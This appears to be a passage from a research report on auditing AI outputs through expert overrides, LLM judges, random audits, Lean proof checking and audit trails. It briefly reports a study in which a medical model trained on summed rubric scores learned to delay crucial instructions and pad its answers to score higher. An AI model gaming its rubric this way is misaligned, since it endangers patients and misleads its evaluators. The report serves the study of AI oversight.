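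There is good evidence that labels like these change decisions. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges, who decide whether defendants await trial in jail or at home. The judges received an algorithm's recommendation in only some cases. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, perhaps because judges expected less blame for a mistaken decision if the algorithm had recommended it.

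Override rates also depend on the format of the AI's output. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians followed a language model's wrong diagnoses 25% to 31% of the time when it gave its standard answer. When it listed several possible diagnoses, they followed its wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. A hospital that switched to the list format could see overrides fall and wrongly conclude that the model had improved.

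Citations can have a similar effect. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians on 736 case-responses. The physicians resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when they thought none of its sources supported it, but only 35% of the time when they thought at least one did. They judged the sources themselves, so some may have found a source supportive because they already believed the answer. Overall, the advice still raised their accuracy from 71% to 83%. But experts will override an AI less often if its mistakes come with plausible citations.

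An institution can measure how much an AI's display affects experts by hiding it from some of them. The Kenyan clinic network Penda Health did this with AI Consult, a tool that reads a clinician's notes and shows a red alert if it finds a serious problem. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study that OpenAI funded and helped to run, Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians. For the other half, Penda ran the tool silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen.

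At first, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, both among clinicians who saw the alerts and among those who didn't. Without the second group for comparison, the unresolved alerts could have been mistaken for a sign that clinicians were rejecting the advice. Penda found that the tool was often slow and that some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had already gone to collect medicines. It sped up the tool, coached the clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who didn't, so better alerts can't explain the fall.

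### Errors that leave no override

Scores can also determine whether an expert can record an override. In the published version of Tempest-Walters's workflow, the interface offers an override only when at least one alignment score is medium or low. When both scores are high, the expert must still confirm that the output is properly grounded before exporting it, but the workflow records "Override: no" and offers no corrective option. The record therefore contains little evidence of errors that the judge misses.

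Tempest-Walters's own eye study had only one override, and the published workflow would apparently have logged even that as agreement, because GPT-5's answer had two high scores.

The judge's screening greatly changes the counts. Suppose the judge gives two high scores to 700 of the 1,000 outputs, including 30 of the 100 wrong ones. Experts can then override only the other 300. At the same rates as before, they reject 35 of the 70 wrong outputs in this group and 23 of the 230 correct ones. The record therefore contains 58 overrides and misses 65 of the 100 errors.

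If the institution now applies the Rogan–Gladen correction with its experts' usual accuracy, it gets

$$\frac{0.058 + 0.90 - 1}{0.50 + 0.90 - 1} \approx -0.105$$

The calculation gives an impossible negative error rate because the experts' accuracy no longer describes the whole process. The judge and experts together reject 35% of wrong outputs and accept 97.4% of correct ones. Using these rates instead gives the correct error rate of 10%. The institution would have to measure both rates on cases that go through the full workflow.

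Penda's data suggest how often a favourable rating can miss errors. Independent physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where AI Consult's last rating of the diagnosis was green, meaning no problem, compared with 46.2% where it was red. For treatment, the figures were 33.6% and 68.1%. For the choice of tests, error rates barely differed by colour. The tool was checking clinicians rather than another AI, and the physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, but a green rating clearly wasn't enough reason to skip a review.

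Tempest-Walters could fix much of this by letting experts override any output, whatever its scores. Hiding the scores in a random sample of cases until the expert had decided would also show how many overrides the scores cause.

### Scrutiny and shared habits

Experts check an AI's output more closely when a mistake would be serious. Suppose an AI is wrong 10% of the time in both high-risk and low-risk cases. In high-risk cases, experts reject 80% of its errors and 15% of its correct outputs. In low-risk cases, they reject 30% of its errors and 5% of its correct outputs. The override rate would be 21.5% in high-risk cases and 7.5% in low-risk cases, so the AI would look almost three times worse in high-risk cases even though its accuracy is the same.

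Tempest-Walters calls this surveillance bias. He proposes dividing cases by risk level, which makes comparisons within a level fairer. To tell whether the AI is worse in high-risk cases than in low-risk ones, the institution also has to measure its reviewers' accuracy at each level.

Experts can override less when they are under scrutiny. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who faced competitive elections. Just before the vote, these judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate at which defendants missed court or were arrested again hardly changed. An analyst who saw only the overrides might have thought the algorithm had briefly become more accurate.

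Habits that a whole profession shares are harder to detect. If clinicians routinely give antibiotics for fever, they will reject an AI's correct advice to withhold them and accept its incorrect advice to prescribe them. Many experts will then override the AI in the same way, and such agreement normally makes a pattern more convincing. If the institution then adjusts the AI to match its clinicians, the habit becomes the standard for judging later outputs.

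This may be a real problem for AI Consult. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial at Penda, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, and found no evidence that the tool changed how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly to patients with fever. They suggest the habit may be too ingrained, but the group was small enough that the trial could have missed a sizeable effect.

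Financial incentives can produce the same kind of consistency. Singh and colleagues point out that a clinic paid for each visit earns income and shifts risk to someone else when it refers a heart-failure patient to a cardiologist instead of starting the recommended drug. Clinicians at many such clinics might make the same choice, but their agreement would reflect the payment system much more than the drug's merits.

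As with any shared bias, adding similar reviewers won't help, but evidence about what happened to the patients might.

### The missing outcome

Outcomes are a better standard than experts' opinions, but an institution sees only the outcome of the action it took. Suppose an AI recommends approving a loan and the loan officer rejects the application. Because the bank never makes the loan, it never finds out whether the officer saved it money by preventing a default or turned away a customer who would have repaid.

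When the officer instead approves someone the AI would have rejected, the bank can tell from the repayments whether she was right. It can therefore grade her lenient overrides but not her harsh ones. An officer who only overrides the AI to reject applicants can have a spotless record, because the loans she refused can't default.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way around this problem for bail decisions. They studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm recommended release or detention for each defendant. Unlike today's language models, it was a simple prediction tool that added up points for factors such as earlier arrests. Judges overrode 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations, or 18% of all recommendations.

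By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested for a new crime before trial. This gave the researchers a clear measure of success, but defendants kept in jail could do neither, so the researchers had no outcomes for them. Under simple worst-case and best-case assumptions about those defendants, anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges could have been doing worse than the algorithm.

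The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their results showed roughly what would happen if every judge released such people. The researchers extrapolated from these results to estimate how much misconduct would occur if the algorithm alone chose whom to release.

They then compared each judge $j$ with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate $R_j$:

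$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{\text{algorithm}}(R_j)$$

where $M$ is the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. Using the same release rate matters because a strict judge can have low misconduct simply by detaining more people. A positive $\Delta_j$ means that the judge chose less well than the algorithm would have.

On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, but the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify them reliably.

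The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked alike on the information it used. They differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the good judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the bad judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The bad judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial.

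This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn about an AI from override patterns alone. The most common pattern in this court came from judges who were worse than the algorithm, so an engineer who adjusted the algorithm to match them would probably have made it less accurate.

### Screeners who resisted wrong scores

Overrides can be much more useful when the AI has an obvious fault and the experts have the information to notice it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where screeners decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, screeners saw a risk score from 1 to 20 that a statistical model calculated from government records. The highest-risk cases carried a "mandatory" label, and a screener who didn't want to investigate one needed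 a supervisor's approval.

A software glitch gave the model some incorrect inputs, so it sometimes displayed the wrong score. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared both versions with the screeners' decisions in 11,802 referrals.

The screeners often resisted the wrong scores. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. They seem to have had good reason, since more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except in the highest range.

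The mandatory labels show how much a single override was worth. Screeners declined to investigate 34% of all cases with the label, and 43% of those that had it by mistake. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong label} \mid \text{override})}{P(\text{wrong label})} = \frac{0.43}{0.34} \approx 1.26$$

So if 10% of the labels were wrong, about 13% of the overridden labels would be wrong. Screeners had other legitimate reasons not to investigate, such as a recent investigation of the same family, so most of their overrides did not mean they thought the score was wrong.

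De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the screeners did well. They heard the call themselves and could look up the correct records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so newer staff might do worse. The tool showed only a score, not its inputs. Seeing the inputs might have helped screeners discover the glitch, but might also have discouraged them from checking the original records.

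These results are compatible with those from the bail court. The bail judges usually decided from a short written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so they had little extra information, and their algorithm was working as intended. The question in the child-welfare study was also easier. It was whether screeners departed from the tool more often when its score was wrong, not whether their decisions were better overall than the tool's would have been.

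### Clinicians and language models

Language models give advice on many more questions than a risk score does, and researchers can't recalculate the correct answer afterwards, so studies of how the models are used depend on panels of experts.

In Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues' (2026) *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations from 2024 in which Penda's clinicians had asked an early version of AI Consult for advice. Clinicians didn't act on the AI's harmful advice in 48 of 115 cases (42%), close to the 50% in the worked example.

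But in 362 consultations, clinicians kept to a potentially harmful plan even though the AI had given them helpful advice. Adding the 48 cases of harmful advice gives about 410 rejections, with the AI at fault in roughly one in eight. The panel's verdicts were partly subjective, and one reviewer contributed 10 of the 37 concerns about the AI's advice that the panel classed as major. Still, a great many verdicts would have to be wrong for these rejections to be good evidence against the AI.

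The later randomised trial had a similar result. A panel of six family physicians reviewed 1,000 outputs that had triggered red alerts. They considered 91.8% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians did not follow 232 of the outputs. The panel considered at most 42 of these unsafe or inappropriate, so at least 190 (82%) were outputs it had not faulted.

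Clinicians partly followed another 573 outputs. This was the most common response, but a yes-or-no override field can't represent it properly. The panel judged 716 of the clinicians' 1,000 decisions unjustified, and at least 484 of those must have been full or partial acceptances. A record of overrides alone would have left out most of the decisions the panel criticised.

The panel's judgement isn't conclusive either. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If clinicians were ignoring as much valuable advice as the panel thought, the harm to patients was small or slow to appear.

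### What makes an override informative

Singh and colleagues propose a record that would help separate the AI's faults from the expert's. It includes the patient's condition, the AI's recommendation, whether the clinician accepted, modified or rejected it, and what she did instead. It also includes the clinician's identity, the payment contract and the patient's outcome at follow-up. Knowing who the clinician is helps even when she agrees, because if she accepts 95% of the AI's recommendations, one more acceptance is little evidence that the advice was good.

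When an expert gives a specific reason for an override, other people can check it. In one example, an experienced doctor rejects a heart-failure drug because the patient's potassium is 5.6. An engineer can find out whether the AI had that result, and another doctor can say whether it justified the decision. Neither would be possible if the doctor had recorded only "clinical judgement" as the reason.

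The corrective option shows what the expert preferred, and Tempest-Walters considers patterns in these options the most valuable signal in the record. But his system takes the option from the document that the expert exports, often after she has asked the AI to revise its answer, and the revised answer may only repeat her opinion. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested language models on 61 difficult published cases, with and without a clinician's reasoning, which was sometimes deliberately misleading. Model and clinician had at least three diagnoses in common in 65.8% of simulations without the reasoning and 93.5% with it. The system should therefore save the expert's preferred option before she prompts the AI again, and nobody should treat the AI's later agreement as a second opinion.

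A blind second opinion is much more informative. Suppose a second expert in the worked example reviews the 140 overridden outputs without knowing that a colleague rejected them. If she is equally accurate and her mistakes are independent of his, she will reject 25 of the 50 wrong outputs and 9 of the 90 correct ones. Of the 34 outputs that both experts reject, 74% are wrong, compared with 36% of the original 140. She should also review some accepted outputs. A random 200 of the 860 would contain about 12 of the missed errors, though she would find only half of them and would also reject about 19 correct outputs.

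Outcomes can settle some of the remaining disagreements if the institution finds out what happens when it takes the other action. A bank could make small loans to a few randomly chosen applicants whom its officers turned down. A hospital usually can't experiment like this with treatments it believes are worse. But if it assigns patients to doctors more or less at random, it can compare how patients fare under doctors who often override the AI and under doctors who seldom do.

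## Can expert judgement be extended to outputs no expert reads or can check?

An institution can extend expert judgement to outputs that no expert reads by having a language model apply the experts' standards to every output, as long as experts check a random sample. Extending it to outputs that are too difficult for experts to check is harder. Machine-checked proofs have solved much of this problem in mathematics, but medicine, law and ethics have nothing comparable.

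### Giving a judge the experts' rubric

One vendor's software drafts notes for more than a million medical consultations a week, according to Abou Mrad and colleagues. An LLM judge can read all of these notes, which clinicians can't. The clinicians first write a rubric and use it to mark a set of notes. The developers give the judge the rubric and some of the marked notes as examples, then compare its verdicts with the clinicians' on the remaining notes. If the verdicts match well enough, the developers keep the judge's model, instructions and settings unchanged, because changing any of them would mean testing it again. In an audit of AI note-taking products, rewording an LLM judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

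As with human reviewers, the hospital should count missed faults and false alarms separately. If five of 100 notes are unsafe, a judge that passes every note agrees with the clinicians on 95. A judge that flags ten notes, including all five unsafe ones, also agrees with them on 95.

Recent figures for agreement between judges and people vary greatly with the task:

| What the judges did | Result | Source |
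|---|---|---|
| Sorted the reasons an AI reviewer gave for rejecting correct work | Kappa of 0.71 to 0.76 with human annotators, who reached 0.87 with each other | Chen and colleagues |
| Picked the better of two chatbot answers | Matched users' preferences about 62% of the time | Gao and colleagues |
| Passed or failed answers from a children's medicine system | Passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians rated unsafe | Abou Mrad and colleagues |
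| Looked for facts removed from clinical notes | Little better than chance | Abou Mrad and colleagues |

The users in the second row were members of the public, so only the medical results compare judges with experts in the usual sense. Those results are worrying because the judges missed the faults that matter most. In the children's medicine study, the same judges had agreed with physicians when rating safety on a graded scale, so agreement in one format doesn't guarantee agreement in another.

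Judges were good at noticing added or altered content but worse at noticing removed facts, and telling them to check for completeness hardly helped. They improved somewhat when they had to look in the note for each fact from the consultation transcript.

### Correcting the judge with a random audit

Suppose a judge marks 8% of a hospital's 10,000 discharge letters as faulty. Experts then review 500 letters chosen at random, without seeing the judge's verdicts. They find faults in 12% of these letters, while the judge had marked 9% of the same letters. The judge's rate in the sample was three percentage points too low, so the hospital adds three points to the judge's overall rate:

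$$\hat E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in A}(Y_i - J_i) = 8\% + (12\% - 9\%) = 11\%$$

Here $J_i$ is 1 if the judge marks letter $i$ as faulty and 0 otherwise, $Y_i$ is the experts' verdict coded the same way, and $A$ is the set of $n$ audited letters out of $N$. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference.

The corrected figure is more precise than the experts' 12% alone if the judge is reasonably accurate. Suppose the experts and the judge both fault 35 of the 500 letters, the experts alone fault another 25, and the judge alone faults another 10. The corrected figure then has a margin of error of a little over two percentage points, compared with nearly three for the experts' figure. The experts would have to read about 760 letters to match that precision without the judge.

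Random selection matters more than the judge's accuracy because it makes the gap between judge and experts in the sample a fair estimate of the gap in the rest of the letters. If the judge marked 8% of letters at random, the corrected estimate would still be right on average, but less precise, with a margin of nearly four points.

A good judge can't make up for a biased sample. On the figures above, if the experts reviewed only the letters the judge marked as faulty, they would confirm 35 out of every 45, and the hospital would estimate the fault rate at about 6% instead of the true 11%.

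Random selection doesn't have to mean an equal chance for every letter. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, describe a method that gives each output its own probability of audit, $\pi_t$, and updates the rule as expert verdicts come in. No output's probability may fall below a fixed minimum. In a simple version of their estimator, each output contributes

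$$\hat m_t + \frac{R_t}{\pi_t}\,(Y_t - \hat m_t)$$

where $\hat m_t$ is the expert verdict predicted from the judges' scores, and $R_t$ is 1 if an expert audits the output and 0 if not. An output with a one-in-twenty chance of audit counts twenty times if the draw selects it, since it stands in for nineteen similar outputs that nobody read. On average $R_t/\pi_t$ is 1, so the prediction cancels out and the expert's verdict remains, however bad the prediction was. If some outputs had no chance of audit, no weighting could make up for them.

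Gao and colleagues tested this on simulated judges that were biased, made errors with a correlation of 0.82, or failed together on about 8% of cases. The 95% ranges remained reliable in all three tests. They also stay valid if the auditor checks them continually and stops once they are narrow enough, whereas ordinary confidence intervals lose their guarantee.

The probability of sending each output to an expert affects how much expert time the audit needs. The method mostly sends experts the outputs on which their verdict is hardest to predict. In the simulation, this took about 10% fewer expert labels than giving every output the same chance. Choosing outputs on which the judges disagreed did markedly worse than equal chances, likely in part because judges' own quirks can make them disagree about outputs that experts would find easy. On real comparisons of chatbot answers, the method needed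 about 870 human labels to estimate a judge's agreement with users to within a range of ten percentage points, while the best rival method needed about 1,100.

The method assumes that the human verdict is correct and that the kind of output doesn't change over time. Both assumptions are unsafe in a hospital, because experts disagree with one another and a model update could make last month's correction wrong. The experts also must not see the judge's verdicts, because drifting towards them would shrink the gap the experts are supposed to measure. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy at reading mammograms.

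### Trusting a single verdict

The audit estimates how many letters are faulty but doesn't identify them. On the figures above, about 500 of the 9,200 letters the judge passed contain a fault. To deal with individual letters, the hospital has to rely on the judge's verdicts and reasons.

A language model can repeat its verdict on a text while giving different reasons for it. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four language models answer yes-or-no questions about 320 AI-written performance reviews and career statements, running each model 90 times per text. The models repeated their own verdicts more than 99% of the time. Shergadwala grouped each model's stated reasons and measured the share of runs in the largest group. That share was only 19% when the question was whether a review stayed within 200 words, because the models kept giving different word counts. It was above 90%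 for questions about specific items in the text, such as whether a review included two project examples.

Some of this instability is harmless. A judge might call a career statement "action-oriented" because of the word "transform" in one run and "lead" in another, and both could be good evidence. But a text can't have both 185 and 192 words, and a manager who saw a precise count in the judge's report could reasonably assume that the judge had counted. The four judges are well behind today's best models, which may count better. Either way, Shergadwala's remedy is sensible, which is to use ordinary code for anything it can check exactly, such as length or the presence of a required phrase, and language models only for the rest.

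A judge's verdict can also change with how the work looks. AI agents often attach an account of the steps they took, and *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that a thorough account made judges less likely to miss errors. Five models had to accept or reject restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. The recommendation and the customer reviews stayed the same, and only the account and the labels on the reviews varied.

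The models caught 99–100% of the bad recommendations at every level of detail. But when the reviews didn't name the restaurant they described, false alarms rose from 39% with no account to 60% with a detailed one. Signal detection theory separates a judge's ability to tell good work from bad, $d'$, from its readiness to reject, $c$:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

$H$ is the share of bad work rejected, $F$ is the share of good work rejected, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. With a detailed account, $d'$ rose from 2.42 to 2.66, so the judges were no worse at telling good work from bad. But $c$ fell from −0.94 to −1.59, so they were much more inclined to reject work, whether good or bad.

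Most of the rise came from three of the five models. The worst, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, rejected 58% of correct recommendations, and 96% when the account also included a claim to have double-checked a requirement. Its confidence was about 94 out of 100 when it was wrong and 95 when it rightly accepted, so filtering by confidence would not have removed the mistakes. The two Claude models changed much less. Naming the restaurant on each review cut false alarms sharply for every model, but in the three susceptible models false alarms still rose as the account became more detailed.

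The experiment used only 19 tasks and always had the evidence of the error on the screen, so it can't show whether an agent's polished account would hide a subtler mistake. Even so, false alarms give experts more to read. Suppose experts read everything a judge rejects among 1,000 outputs, 100 of which are flawed. With a false alarm rate of 39%, they read about 450 outputs. At 60%, they read 640, and only one in six is flawed. Removing the agent's account before the judge sees the work would be an easy precaution.

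Judges become less trustworthy when developers use their scores to improve the system. A team that tries fifty prompts and keeps the one the judge scores highest may be choosing the prompt whose errors the judge can't detect. In one study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points according to the judge, but by only 13.1 according to a judge from another model family. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the old and new systems on cases that weren't used in development, with assessors who don't know which system is which.

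### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

A random audit is only as reliable as the experts' verdicts, and some outputs are too hard for experts to judge. In October 2026, OpenAI presented mathematicians with hundreds of such outputs at once. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company published an internal model's work on 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Within a day, the company withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on.

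About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts did. Lean's core program checks each step of a proof against the rules of logic, so it would have rejected a proof with a sign error like that one.

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains why this has only recently become practical. People used to translate proofs into code by hand, and the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. AI can now do the translation. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its agents had written in 11 days. A computer can check all 13 million lines of the proof, which nobody will ever read in full.

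Formal checking also finds mistakes that experts have missed. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that their work exposed a problem in a published argument for one of the theorems involved, and that they had to complete the proof by a different route.

What Lean can't settle is whether the code states the theorem that the paper claims. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, and a careless programmer might write that no natural numbers satisfy

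$$a^n + b^n = c^n \quad \text{for } n \ge 3$$

Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so this version is false when $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all 0. Lean would accept the statement but never a proof of it, so the programmer would discover the mistake. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If the programmer accidentally restricted the theorem to numbers that are both odd and even, Lean would accept a proof at once, because there are no such numbers.

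In OpenAI's release, about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code had code that didn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper's main theorem is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem posed in 1960, but the code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw the code beside the paper could easily think that the computer had checked the main result.

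An expert can usually compare a statement with a paper quickly, but some statements depend on long chains of definitions. The classification of finite simple groups has a formal proof of 43.1 million lines, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. As of November, the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. According to the post, the best evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof works. This is reasonable evidence, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. Even so, a few specialists could check the 5,600 lines of definitions, though not the 43.1 million lines of proof.

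Someone also has to run the code. The Xena author's computer ran out of memory on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic had to lend him a much larger one. Lean can also have bugs, and in August its developers dealt with one that affected the soundness of its core. Users can export proofs and check them independently (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*), so a second program can reduce this risk.

Beyond checking the manuscripts' logic, mathematicians still have to decide which results matter, whether earlier work deserves credit and what a proof teaches them. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises better citations and exposition in future releases. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) reports that the mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion". Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports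 that human mathematicians at the company Axiom, whose software writes proofs in Lean, write the explanation for each proof.

### Smaller parts and AI critics

When no computer can check the whole output, experts can divide it into parts that they can check. Mathematicians who use Lean already work this way. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, compares the mathematician to a program manager who designs the structure of a large proof while people around the world fill in the pieces. They don't have to trust one another, because Lean checks that each piece proves what it is supposed to prove.

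Without such a check, small risks add up. If an argument has 100 steps and each has a 1% chance of containing an error that its reviewer misses, the chance that at least one error survives is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Reviewers also need to know which parts depend on which. OpenAI could withdraw the two dependent manuscripts promptly because it knew they used the faulty construction.

The parts of an answer can also look fine while the whole answer gets worse. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a study in which developers trained a medical model on the sum of its scores for separate rubric items. The model learned to delay the crucial instruction, such as calling an ambulance, and make up the lost points with extra advice. Its answers became less appropriate after training, as measured by criteria that physicians had written and the developers had held back. Somebody therefore has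 to judge the complete answer as well.

A third approach is to have another AI criticise the output and let an expert judge the criticism. A specialist might take weeks to find a wrong sign in a fifty-page proof, but if a critic points to the line, she may need only minutes to check whether the critic is right. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on computer code. People working with an AI critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer bugs that weren't there. The experts mainly helped by throwing out bad criticism.

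Critics are most useful when they cite evidence that the expert can look up. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, about 60% of the false alarms came with the complaint that the judge couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. That complaint disappeared once the reviews were labelled. An expert could dismiss such a criticism quickly if she had the original reviews, but not if she saw only the critic's conclusion.

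When a critic finds nothing wrong with an output, that is much weaker evidence than when it points out an error. The critic may share the author's mistake, and the expert may read less carefully because the critic found nothing. The Stanford and UK AI Security Institute experiment showed that AI help can reduce the share of errors people catch even when their overall accuracy does not fall. Experts should therefore also read a random sample of the outputs that the critic passed.

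### Why medicine, law and ethics are harder

Formal checking works when someone can write down exactly what a correct answer is. A theorem is such a description, and software often has one too. De Moura describes an AI that translated zlib, a widely used file-compression library, into Lean and then proved the new code correct for every possible input, which testing could never have done. People still have to agree on what "correct" means, but for a compression program they can require, for instance, that unpacking a file returns the original.

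No one can write a similar description for the man with back pain. A program could check that his prescribed dose is within the limit for his weight, or that two of his drugs don't interact. But whether he needs a surgeon depends on what the doctor feels when she examines his spine, how his pain is likely to develop and how much he fears an operation. A proof that the recommendation follows from his record would be of little use if the record left out a symptom, such as numbness in his foot.

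Legal work is similar. Code can calculate whether a tenant gave 30 days' notice, but it can't prove that a landlord behaved "reasonably", because courts settle the meaning of that word case by case. Ethical questions are harder still because people disagree about the standard itself. Those who disagree about whether a dying patient should hear the full prognosis aren't making logical errors that a proof could expose, and writing one side's standard into code would only hide whose view it was.

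Splitting work into parts and criticising it can be used more widely in these fields than proof can, because neither method needs a complete definition of a right answer. A critic can point out that a discharge letter omits a drug, and a lawyer can check each citation in a brief. With both methods, a person still has to make the final judgement and may be no better at it than before.

### Should experts keep a veto?

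If machines can check work that experts can't, it isn't obvious that experts should still be able to block it. Mathematicians are now debating a version of this question. Mathlib, the main shared library of Lean mathematics, accepts only material that human experts have checked. Its contributors have written 2.5 million lines since 2017. Anthropic's agents wrote about five times as much in 11 days, so human reviewers would slow the library's growth if they had to read everything AI can produce. Hales reports that the Mathematics Autoformalization Project, launched in September 2026, aims to put "all known math into formal code".

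In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five other leading figures in the field support formalising mathematics on a large scale but warn that doing it badly would probably "do lasting damage". For example, Lean would accept a flawed definition, other people would build on it, and thousands of correct proofs might then be about the wrong thing.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because vetoing definitions takes far less work than vetoing proofs. An expert who rejects a bad definition catches a problem that Lean can't, but rejecting a checked proof on a hunch helps only if the hunch leads her to a misstatement or a bug. Authors may also do some of this work. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) offers instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own papers, and authors should know better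 than anyone what they meant their theorems to state.

The case against giving experts a veto is that they often use it badly. In medicine, critics argue that adding a doctor to a consistently better AI only adds noise, and most of the bail judges who overrode their algorithm made worse decisions than it would have. The argument is stronger for outputs that an expert can't evaluate, because she has little to go on except her impression.

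But if the doctor's veto is removed, an LLM judge would have to check most medical advice instead. A judge that passes nine in ten unsafe answers can't replace a doctor, who may also know about the numb foot. Until a hospital has tested its judge against blind expert review and patients' outcomes, it has little basis for letting the judge overrule her.

The right answer also depends on what happens when the veto is wrong. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend requiring more evidence for changes that could do more harm, reach more patients or be harder to reverse. A hospital could apply the same test to vetoes. If the family doctor wrongly blocks the referral to a surgeon, she can correct her mistake at the six-week review. A doctor who wrongly blocks a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke may have only hours to change her mind, so her hospital should have a second specialist ready to review the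 decision at once.

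## How can the reviewers be audited, and what does the law require?

An institution can audit its reviewers by keeping a full record of each review and testing them on cases whose answers it knows or can check independently. The European Union's AI Act will require some of this record-keeping, but its main duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027. A company could keep every log the Act requires and still not know whether its reviewers catch errors.

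### What an audit trail must hold

An audit trail has to let an outsider reconstruct what someone decided, on what advice and on what grounds. For the man with back pain, it might contain these invented entries:

| What the trail holds | Example | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| The output as shown | "Refer to a spinal surgeon", with a justification and a "high alignment" label | Whether the display could have swayed the doctor |
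| Versions | The model, its instructions, the documents it could search and the clinic's guideline that day | Whether the same fault could happen now |
| The reviewer's role | Family doctor, who can decline a referral alone | Whether she had the competence and authority |
| What she saw, and when | Examination notes saved at 9:58, recommendation opened at 10:04 | Whether she examined him first |
| The verdict | Not followed; physiotherapy, review in six weeks | What the patient got instead |
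| The reason | No numbness or weakness in the legs | Whether the notes support it |
| Later changes | Referred to a surgeon at six weeks, with the first entry kept | Whether anyone rewrote the record once the outcome was known |

Version changes are easy to overlook. *LAAF* points out that vendors change a model's weights and safety features after release, and the organisations that use it change its instructions and the documents it searches. The system an inspector examines may therefore differ from the one that gave the advice a week earlier. The clinic also needs to keep old versions of its guideline, or a doctor who followed the rule in force at the time may appear to have broken it.

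Software should add later changes as new entries and leave the old ones unchanged, because a doctor who learns that her patient got worse has a motive to make her original reason look better.

AI agents need a longer audit trail, because one approval at the end doesn't show which step went wrong. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a "decision–action lineage" that follows a case from the source data to the recommendation, the decision, the action and its effect. The lineage has a separate entry for each time one agent hands work to another.

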